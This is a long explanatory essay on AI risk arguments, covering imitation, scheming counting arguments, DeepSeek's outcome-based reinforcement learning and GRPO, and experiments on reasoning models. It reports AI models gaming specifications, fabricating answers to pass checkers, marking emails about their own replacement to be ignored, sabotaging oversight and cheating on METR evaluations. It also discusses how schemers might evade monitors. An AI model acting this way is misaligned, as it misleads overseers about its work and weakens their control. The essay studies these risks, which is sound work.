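*Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, describes models like GPT-3 as simulators that can continue a text by simulating whoever or whatever might be producing it. If the text is a conversation between a thief and a priest, the model has to continue both sides. Each character has goals, but there is no more reason to think the model itself has the thief's goals than the priest's.

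Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, used a similar idea to argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced AI imitator should imitate humans well, so it would be unlikely to take over and let everyone die.

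Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter considered involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. Yudkowsky had pointed out that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter replied that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. An imitator predicting what a manager will type might work out how the manager could get computers built by sending emails and making payments, but working this out doesn't send the emails or make the payments.

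David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter answered that if doing X as well as possible includes taking over the world to make sure of it, the two are easy to tell apart, because nobody in the training data has ever done that.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a harder case, a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter doubted that such a system could survive training by imitation. The network would need one part that predicts what a person would do and another part, the schemer, that decides to go along with the prediction for now. Because a schemer that always approves adds nothing to the prediction, training would tend to repurpose its weights for something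 that does. They also thought that a schemer would have little reason to believe its choices could affect anything after the prediction was finished, because it would never have seen them do so.

The paper co-written by Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, treats the argument from changing weights as less certain because it depends on how the network is built. It treats arguments that don't depend on architecture as much more trustworthy, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like. That is also the main reason people give for studying agent foundations. Here, the same preference leads to the conclusion that one kind of AI is probably safe.

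One reply is Gwern's argument that people pursue goals, so a large enough model trained on enough of their writing will tend to become agentic by learning to imitate them. If he is right, the data matters more than the training method. The same algorithm would produce no agency in a model trained on random strings of letters.

Cohen and Hutter could accept this, because they argue only that an imitator would pursue goals as people do. That is reassuring about extinction but less so about smaller harms, since people have committed fraud and started wars. Their argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations unlike any in the training data, such as when an AI runs as thousands of fast copies.

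Users can also turn an imitator into an agent by giving it tools and telling it to complete a large project. The goal then comes from the instructions, and the whole system may pursue it persistently even if the model alone pursues nothing. Turner listed this among the dangers he does worry about. Theory about goal-pursuers might describe such a system quite well, so the point about imitation is mainly an objection to applying the theory to the model alone.

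### Did anyone expect AI to understand human values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had largely solved a problem MIRI had expected to be hard. He called it value identification, which means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, roughly as ordinary people would. Barnett thought that GPT-4, when asked whether a described outcome would be good, could answer nearly as well as a person.

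Barnett cited Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex, which people at MIRI had often used to explain why alignment is difficult. He also quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

MIRI's defenders replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was making it care. One said that pointing an AI in a chosen direction was about 99 per cent of the problem. Another said that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than 20 per cent of it.

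Barnett had anticipated this reply, and he agreed that MIRI never thought the difficulty was getting an AI to understand human values. An AI might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use what it knew. He thought GPT-4 had provided something more useful than understanding because it answers when people ask about human values.

A better reply is that GPT-4's answers may be good enough for conversation but not as a target for a powerful optimizer. They come from predicting text and from learning which answers people approve of, so they are not a True Name for human values in Wentworth's sense. A system that searched hard for outcomes GPT-4 rated highly might find some that GPT-4 had badly misjudged.

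People in this dispute also used "human values" in two senses. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked about particular outcomes, while some at MIRI meant what people would want if they knew much more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 is clearly good at reporting the first, but it is much harder to test on the second because nobody knows the right answers.

Barnett's evidence should make us more optimistic about one part of the problem, which is getting a usable model of ordinary moral judgement. Developers got one mostly as a by-product of predicting text, which was easier than Soares's sentence suggests. But Barnett didn't claim that developers know how to make an AI pursue what this model rates highly. He said he was uncertain how hard that would be and thought there was little strong evidence either way.

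### Can you predict scheming by counting?

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument for expecting schemers. Other AIs need fairly specific goals to get high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well for now. "More" possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

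Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which Turner quoted at length, that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. A network that has learned to add must give the right answers to sums it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers to them. There are far more ways to be wrong than right, so by this reasoning training should almost always produce a network that memorises.

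A small example shows how extreme this prediction is. There are 100 ways to add one single-digit number to another, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. Suppose a network has learned 80 of the sums correctly. The number of ways to answer the other 20 is

19²⁰ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Only one of the functions that fit the examples gets every sum right, and only about one in a billion gets more than half right. If training picked among these functions at random, we would never see a network that could add.

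Belrose and Pope used the harder case of adding four-digit numbers. They couldn't calculate the proportion of functions that fit the training examples and also get more than half of the unseen sums right, because it was too small for standard high-precision tools. But a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on this task in 2022 did generalize to unseen sums.

The count goes wrong because training adjusts weights rather than picking functions at random, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. For example, reordering the units in a ten-unit layer, along with their connections, gives 10!, or about 3.6 million, arrangements that compute the same function. To rescue the argument, someone would have to estimate what share of possible weight settings leads to scheming and which settings training tends to reach.

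Hubinger agreed that nobody can validly count functions. He said that in his own arguments he had counted settings of the weights, or relied on the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to shorter computer programs. Turner accepted neither approach. Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make such arguments effectively, and Turner thought the Solomonoff prior had even less to do with neural networks than a count of functions.

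Hubinger's original meaning is unclear. In an earlier question-and-answer session, he said that by "model space" he meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs. He described the mapping between them as not quite one to one, but "pretty close". If the mapping were that close, counting functions would be a reasonable shortcut, but the example of addition suggests that it isn't.

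Belrose and Pope's objection applies to an argument meant to cover trained networks in general, whatever their data, so it isn't limited to chatbots. It doesn't refute other arguments for scheming, such as the argument that training favours simple goals and that many simple goals lead to scheming. Turner didn't try to answer such arguments. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he now considers two of his own papers on power-seeking to be examples.

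### What did the critics leave out of their case?

If developers gave up language models, it would still be a mistake to treat trained systems as optimal or to predict their behavior by counting functions. Those two objections concern the theory's own methods. The objections about imitation and human values would lose most of their force, because they depend on training with human text. Turner's point about reward would still apply to any system trained with policy gradients, but he expected some systems that plan by searching to behave differently.

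The critics were fairly careful to limit their claims. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* opens by saying that it offers no positive argument that alignment is easy and doesn't cover deliberate attempts to train an AI to be agentic and autonomous. Turner was disputing the idea that developers could keep scaling up pretraining, add light reinforcement learning from human feedback, and end up with a schemer. One reader thought the chance of this was more like 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent, and Turner agreed.

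In 2024 it was already unclear how many systems this covered. "Light" has no exact definition. A reader suggested it should mean training that steers a model without teaching it anything really new, and guessed that developers were already going beyond that by rewarding models for the results of their coding. Turner accepted that more and stronger reinforcement learning would make schemers more likely.

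Cohen and Hutter stated their exception even more explicitly. They contrasted imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They thought regulators would have to restrict the spread of long-term planners, and wanted to exempt imitators partly so that rules for safer systems wouldn't delay those restrictions. Turner agreed in 2024 that very long training on outcomes could be a very bad idea.

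## What does outcome-based reinforcement learning change?

Turner's 2024 essay set aside systems that developers deliberately train to be agents. A commenter on the essay asked about one way to train such systems, which is to reward a powerful AI for results in rich environments for an extremely long time, until it learns to pursue specific outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. According to the commenter, many people who worry about deceptive AI think this is likely to be the best way to make general and powerful AI, though the commenter didn't find that obvious. Turner replied that it could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it, and it may be broad in scope. He thought this would be more dangerous than pretraining a language model, but he didn't think it was obvious that disaster would follow by default.

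That was in March 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained language models on outcomes. The account shows what this kind of training rewards.

### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek's researchers made one of them, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained base model. They skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen example answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

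In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with each attempt initially limited to 32,768 tokens. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, so a program could score the attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code on test cases. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

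Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its attempts became much longer, and by the end it used words like "mistake", "verify" and "wait" five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at roughly the same point, which may have contributed.

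R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation. In the last stage it also used reward models, which are networks trained to predict whether an answer was helpful or harmless. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards for only the final 400 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems.

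### What does an update reinforce?

DeepSeek used a policy-gradient algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Instead of multiplying each update by the reward itself, GRPO uses a number called the advantage, which compares an attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a question and gets 2 right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are

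correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all 8 attempts are right, or all 8 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them about correctness.

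The advantage belongs to the whole attempt. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(attempt) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(last token)

The update multiplies this whole sum by the advantage, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73, including tokens in wrong turns the model later corrected and in nonsense that happened to come before the right answer.

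Useful tokens stand out only when we add up their scores across attempts. Suppose the model wrote "let me check that" in both correct attempts and in one of the wrong ones. The phrase gets 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. A phrase that appeared once in each of the 8 attempts would get 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Over many questions, training makes the model more likely to write whatever tends to come before a correct answer.

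Pretraining can also make "let me check that" more likely, but it never credits a token for its later effects. The text is already written, so the size of the update doesn't depend on whether the check found anything. In GRPO, the phrase changes what the model writes afterwards, and the update depends on how that turns out. A system that chose its words for their effect on the final answer would do well under this kind of training, which is why people worried about consequentialist systems pay so much attention to it.

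### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

For R1 the share was about 5 per cent. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its predecessor took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, of which only 5,000 came after the base model was finished. R1-Zero took another 101,000 and R1 another 41,000, and DeepSeek spent 5,000 preparing examples for imitation. Even if we count all of the training of R1-Zero and R1 as reinforcement learning, the share is

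142,000 / (2,783,000 + 147,000) ≈ 0.048

Some developers have since gone much further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company, which makes programming tools, scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more computation after pretraining than during it. This is a company's claim about its own specialised coding model, so it is evidence that such training is possible, but not that it is typical.

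The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, the gains across those models, over 18 months, came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but AI companies have since mostly added large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model.

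These accounts don't give a typical share for the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cautions that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, the same amount of computation could now change a model more.

It is also unclear whether the share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped pretraining at different points and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified learner mathematically and finds that the best share rises and then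 falls, with pretraining always getting the most. Neither result is strong evidence about the leading systems, because the second study uses a simplified learner and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is over 30,000 times as large as the model in the first.

Developers also still need pretraining to give models knowledge. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to a smaller total training budget, and DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pretraining. The amount of reinforcement learning could therefore grow even as its share of total training shrinks.

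A training stage's share of computation is a poor measure of its influence on the model. A result that is either right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million, so its correctness scores contained at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. By comparison, its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

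This is a reason to think pretraining shaped most of what R1-Zero knows. It's less reassuring about how the model uses that knowledge. If a base model can already continue a text as either a careful worker or a cheat, very little information is enough to make one of them much more common.

### Why might the old worry apply again?

The argument for renewed relevance has four steps:

1. Outcome-based training rewards actions for their effects.
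2. Developers will use a lot of it, on long and varied tasks.
3. This will produce systems that choose actions for their effects in general, not only on the tasks they practised.
4. Such systems will tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals.

The GRPO formula supports the claim about rewards fairly directly, at least for effects within a single attempt. The forecast that developers will use a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. Most of the disagreement is about how the training generalizes.

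In December 2024, soon after OpenAI announced o3, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that reinforcement learning threatens the safety advantages of pure language modelling. Its author had hoped that companies would stick to pure language modelling because it puts only weak pressure on a system to exceed human ability. On this view, a language model has no reason to plan ahead, and people can read its reasoning. The author didn't mind developers combining many calls to such a model into a larger system, or using human feedback to make it more helpful, but worried about "open-ended" reinforcement learning meant to make the underlying model more capable. That training rewards planning, and human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. It also rewards chains of thought for the answers they lead to, so they may stop showing how the model reached its answer.

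One commenter asked why human feedback should be any different, since it also scores a whole answer and so credits early tokens for what comes later. The author replied that human feedback mostly encourages a model to use what it already knows, while solving hard problems rewards strategy. This seems right as a matter of degree, but it means that the danger depends heavily on how much planning a good score requires, and not on reinforcement learning alone.

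Another commenter pointed out that o1 and o3 learned to give correct answers to questions, not to accomplish things in the world. The author agreed that training on real-world results would be far more dangerous than training on mathematics, but expected it to become common soon.

Developers have moved toward using reinforcement learning to train models to use tools. DeepSeek's R1 couldn't use tools, and it got little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results took too long. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated tasks on a large scale to train the model to use tools. Barber and Denain write in an Epoch AI newsletter that reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score them, are central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.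 Most of these tasks probably still take place on a computer, but an agent that edits files and runs programs changes things outside its own answer.

Some commenters thought reasoning models might be safer. Given two equally capable systems, they would prefer one with a weaker network and a long, readable chain of thought to one that does all its reasoning inside the network. Developers could also paraphrase the chain as the model writes it, which would make it harder to hide messages there. The essay's author objected to holding capability fixed, since the priority should be to avoid building systems above a dangerous level. Both points can be true, because reasoning in text makes a system of a given ability easier to monitor, while training on outcomes produces more capable systems sooner.

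The commenter who questioned Turner in March 2024 also thought that much of the danger in the original scenario came from long reasoning that people couldn't read. R1 and similar models reason in text, so only part of that worry applies to them. It would be a bad sign if developers gave up reasoning in text for efficiency.

A 2026 version of the argument, "Power-seeking agents will likely be developed", breaks it into three variables: how much of the training is reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much general problem-solving they require. In a very short task, an action has few later effects, so the reward mostly reflects whether the action was good in itself. In a longer task, more of an action's value comes from what it makes possible later. General tasks matter because they could train the model to account for consequences in every domain, rather than only in one such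 as mathematics.

R1-Zero scores low on all three. Reinforcement learning took about 3.5 per cent of its computation, each task required one answer, and the questions were mostly mathematics, coding and logic. An agent that had learned from running thousands of different companies for months at a time would score high. But nobody can train on such tasks as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, because a six-month project gives only two results a year. Developers can run many projects at once or simulate them, but these options are expensive or inaccurate. Slow results were already a problem for DeepSeek with software tests that took far less time.

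Competition is a reason to expect developers to keep trying anyway. A system that is good at long tasks could do AI research, so a company that refused to build one might fall behind a company that built one. This argument doesn't show that developers will succeed, or that a system good at long tasks has to seek power.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, starts from a different question, which is how any AI could do something as impressive as founding a company or inventing a new science, since random actions would never achieve it. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who can do such things, or it searches for actions that bring about a future it wants. Systems that search in this way are ruthless by default, he says, because they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get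 caught lying".

Byrnes still credits language models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining and expects superintelligence to come from another kind of AI, so he isn't claiming that reinforcement learning is making language models ruthless. He adds that anyone who does find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge will have to do it by making them consequentialist, and that the result would be equally ruthless. His argument therefore supports the old worry about superintelligence without relying on the recent history of language models, and evidence about R1 does little to confirm or refute it.

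One reader replied that Byrnes had left out a third possibility, in which a language model becomes consequentialist but keeps fairly human goals because it started by imitating people. People pursue outcomes too, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes that lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution gave us and that nobody knows how to program.

In the 2024 discussion with Turner, one participant also argued that heavy outcome-based training wouldn't matter much if it came after safer systems could do safety research about as well as people. This participant expected imitation to remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities almost up to human level. The commenter who had raised the scenario replied that AlphaStar had needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning just to play StarCraft a little worse than the best people. So far, developers have not waited for systems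 that can do safety research at that level before using heavy outcome-based training.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If outcome-based training only helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, the change since 2024 may be smaller than it looks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models could already write the reasoning their trained versions produce. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training continued. Six popular algorithms performed similarly, and none made full use of the base model. Only distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger one, added new patterns of reasoning.

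Training can raise a model's scores while leaving it able to solve a narrower range of problems. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, but after training solve A in 90 per cent and B in none.

| | Average success on one attempt | Problems solved if it gets 200 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 per cent | Almost certainly both |
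| Trained model | 45 per cent | Only A |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but a user who can check 200 answers would prefer the base model, which has a 98 per cent chance of solving B at least once in 200 attempts.

GRPO helps explain this limit. If no attempt in a group succeeds, the correctness reward doesn't change the model. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.16 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. DeepSeek's researchers also thought that pretraining had prepared their model well. The base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select.

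But the limit can move during training. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate on the hard one to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts rises to about 15 per cent, and the model can start learning from it. This may be why longer training sometimes gives a different result. The unusually long ProRL experiments of 2025 are the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can add abilities if developers arrange the problems well, while *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it only selects among abilities the model already had.

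A limit that holds in small training runs may not hold in runs many times larger. DeepScaleR, one of the open projects that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* compares, reported using 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, while R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s.

Saying that an ability was "already in the base model" can also mean very little, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of a theorem nobody has proved. If the base model would need a billion attempts to write that proof and the trained model needs one, it makes little practical difference whether we call the ability new.

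Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities matters for supervision. The commenter in the March 2024 discussion argued that if training teaches a model nothing new, developers can train another copy of the base model to monitor it, and the monitor will be just as competent. Another participant doubted this, because detecting a scheme can be harder than carrying one out. A schemer could spread its plan over many harmless-looking steps, and a monitor would have to detect how they fit together. The original commenter replied that the monitor would have access to everything the other model saw, and that it would help a good deal even if it didn't solve every problem. If reinforcement learning does add abilities, a monitor made from the base model may not recognize what the trained model is doing.

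This dispute matters less to the question of goals than it might seem. Base models can already write as people who scheme, cheat or devote their lives to a cause, so training could make one of these patterns more common without adding any abilities. Training could also add many abilities and leave the model as indifferent to the future as before.

### Would a human-like character survive?

The more optimistic view is that pretraining gives a model a human-like character and outcome-based training mostly preserves it. In one version, Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), a language model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If this is right, we can predict a lot about the model from the sort of person the assistant resembles.

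There are good reasons to think such a character might last. Pretraining comes first and provides far more information. Being decent also rarely lowers a model's score, since tasks like mathematics don't require hostility toward people. Another 2025 paper, "RL's Razor", argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. A model that changes little while learning a task is less likely to lose its other habits.

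DeepSeek's results partly support this. R1-Zero still wrote in human languages and used familiar methods such as checking its work. But it began mixing languages, because the reward didn't penalize that. A smaller model trained without a reward for sticking to one language became less and less consistent in its language. Adding the reward fixed this but made the model slightly worse at coding. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. R1 says "I" more often, because DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite its training examples in a conversational style that users would like. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that these patterns mostly reflect DeepSeek's choices rather than a human-like mind.

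This change of style shows how outcome-based training can erode a human habit that doesn't help with the score, and how developers can restore the habit by training on examples. Honesty and kindness may not change in the same way.

The penalties meant to keep a model close to its starting point are also weaker than they seem. DeepSeek penalized R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero. This happened about 25 times over the run, so small changes could add up to a large one.

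Byrnes expects this kind of drift to eventually outweigh the influence of pretraining. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human text to learn from. To match what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, they would have to invent whole new sciences and keep building on them. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of results could stop errors from piling up, so the influence of pretraining would fade over the centuries.

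A participant in that discussion suggested training the models in good character throughout, which they thought would more likely than not produce nice AIs. People also keep learning all their lives and often interpret what they learn in ways that reinforce their values. Byrnes answered that character training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. The further a model moves from that writing, the less reason there is to expect that saying it will be honest will make it so. If developers used a fixed judge instead, a strong enough learner would find ways to fool it.

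Byrnes's reply is most convincing for a system that learns for centuries without human input, which he doubts language models could do. For a model with a few months of reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, persistence seems more plausible. But if training selects a character, as the persona view holds, then rewarding a model for cheating may select the character of a cheat, who might also behave badly in ways the developers didn't score.

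### Getting good at outcomes and wanting them

A model can learn to reach outcomes without wanting them. GRPO makes successful attempts more likely, and a model can succeed by wanting the answer to be right, by wanting the reward, or just by having good habits. Turner's example of the red object illustrates this with a robot, and the behavioral selection model, a framework from December 2025, applies the same idea to advanced AI. Training favours whatever motivations lead to behaviour that scores well. If two motivations lead to the same behaviour in training, they can't be distinguished by their scores.

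Take a model that writes code, with a reward for passing tests. At least four kinds of motivation could produce the same record.

| What drives the model | In training | If it could secretly edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the user's problem | Writes code that passes | Leaves them alone |
| Getting a high score | Writes code that passes | Edits them |
| Gaining influence after training | Writes code that passes | Does whichever makes release more likely |
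| Habits that worked before | Writes code that passes | Depends on which habit applies |

In GRPO, if 2 of a group's 8 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73, whichever of the four motivations produced it. Training favours one motivation over another only when the two lead to different results. If models could edit the tests unnoticed in 1 task out of 100, a model that cared about its score would do slightly better on average than one that cared about the user. Fixing those tests would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't select against a score-seeking model that behaved well because the tests were sound.

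The model's motivations before reinforcement learning also matter. If pretraining makes a helpful character far more common than a power-seeking one, and both score equally well, the rewards don't favour the rarer one. The persona view concerns which motivations are available at the start, and the selection view concerns which of them training can remove, so the two fit together.

More varied tasks could push in either direction. Separate habits for each task become harder to learn as the number of tasks grows, so training should favour something more general, such as working out the goal and how to reach it. This is close to Soares's argument about long projects. But if each task's instructions give a different goal, a model does best by taking its goal from the instructions each time. A fixed goal of its own would help only when it happened to match the instructions. Training on many tasks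 with different goals might therefore produce a very capable system that pursues whatever its user has just asked for, as Christiano suggested language models might.

In every task, the model gets a score, and it usually does better with more time, more information and fewer interruptions. If training instills any lasting goals, these seem the most likely candidates. A goal of getting a high score would come closest to what Bostrom predicted in 2014, though it would arise by a different route.

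Task length limits this too. GRPO credits a token only for effects that show up in the score for its own attempt. If a model did something that gave it more influence a year later, that influence would earn no reward. A goal that extends beyond the end of the task would have to come from human writing or from the way a habit learned within tasks generalizes. With longer tasks, the habit would not have to generalize as far, but even a model trained on six-month projects would get no direct reward for what happens in the seventh month.

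The third step of the argument for renewed relevance is therefore plausible but incomplete. Outcome-based training is much closer than pretraining to the conditions under which strong optimization should produce coherent agents, and longer tasks will bring it closer. But a rising score shows only that a model is getting better at the task. To find out which goals it has learned, researchers have to test it in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

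## What do experiments show about goal pursuit in reasoning models?

A reasoning model's high score could come from a lasting goal, pursuit of the score itself, or habits that tend to work. Researchers have looked for evidence by giving models chances to cheat, asking about their preferences, measuring their effort, and checking whether their mistakes follow a pattern. They have found much more evidence of cheating for a score than of lasting goals, though few researchers set out to distinguish the two.

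### Do reasoning models cheat more?

Specification gaming is much the same as reward hacking, but it can also happen after training. Earlier research on it in reasoning models mostly covered coding and simple games such as chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces a wider set of eight tests, five of which involve no coding.

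In one test, the model gets several small tasks, each in its own file, but one of the files is empty. The model can read the program that will check its work, and this program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model counts as cheating if it makes up an answer for the empty file without saying the file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and summarised an article that didn't exist.

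Another test comes closer to showing whether a model acts for the sake of consequences. The model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. One email from a colleague comes in two versions. The first recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model's own role, and the second recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, a different program. If the model marked the first version to be ignored in 30 per cent of runs and the second in 10 per cent, its cheating rate would be the difference, 20 percentage points. A model with no goal of avoiding replacement should treat the two versions about the same.

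All the leading models cheated at least sometimes in most of the tests. Grok 4 cheated most, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. On average, models cheated most on three tests: easy coding problems with one faulty check, multiple-choice questions where the prompt said a wrong answer would score well, and a sales job where they could meet their quota only by recording invalid sales.

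To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model further to produce the second. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. An increase of 170 per cent would take a model from cheating 10 per cent of the time to 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding tests and 43 per cent in the others, as one might expect if models had learned to cheat mainly on coding tasks and then carried some of that behaviour over to other tasks.

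This is fairly good evidence that the training makes cheating more common. It is weaker evidence that outcome-based rewards are the reason, because the pairs also differ in other ways. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 partly on examples of good reasoning. The later models were also more capable, and some of the earlier ones couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, so they couldn't tell how much of the cheating came from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it taught.

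It is also unclear whether the models were working out how to get a high score. If they were, more reasoning should lead to more cheating. All six models tested at different settings cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it, so their cheating looks more like habit than planning.

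Telling a model not to use a particular trick reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. In the sales test, cheating fell almost to zero. A model that pursued only a high score would have no reason to obey unless it expected disobeying to lower that score. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from models misjudging what people wanted. But the instruction worked less well in the coding tests, and real users can't list every trick in advance.

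The paper also cites earlier experiments in which rewarding models for exploiting flawed tests made them more likely to sabotage code or human oversight elsewhere. Sabotaging oversight is more worrying than cheating on a test because it doesn't necessarily improve a score. The sabotage could mean that the models had learned a broader aim, but the persona view would also predict it.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

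At least one leading model now cheats often enough to interfere with measuring what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

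By that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that it was over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when METR counted the same attempts as successes. When METR left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds fairly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success and 30% if it counts as failure.

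| How the tester treats cheating | Successes | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | Under 20 hours |
| Leaves it out | 3 of 6 | 50 per cent | 20 hours |
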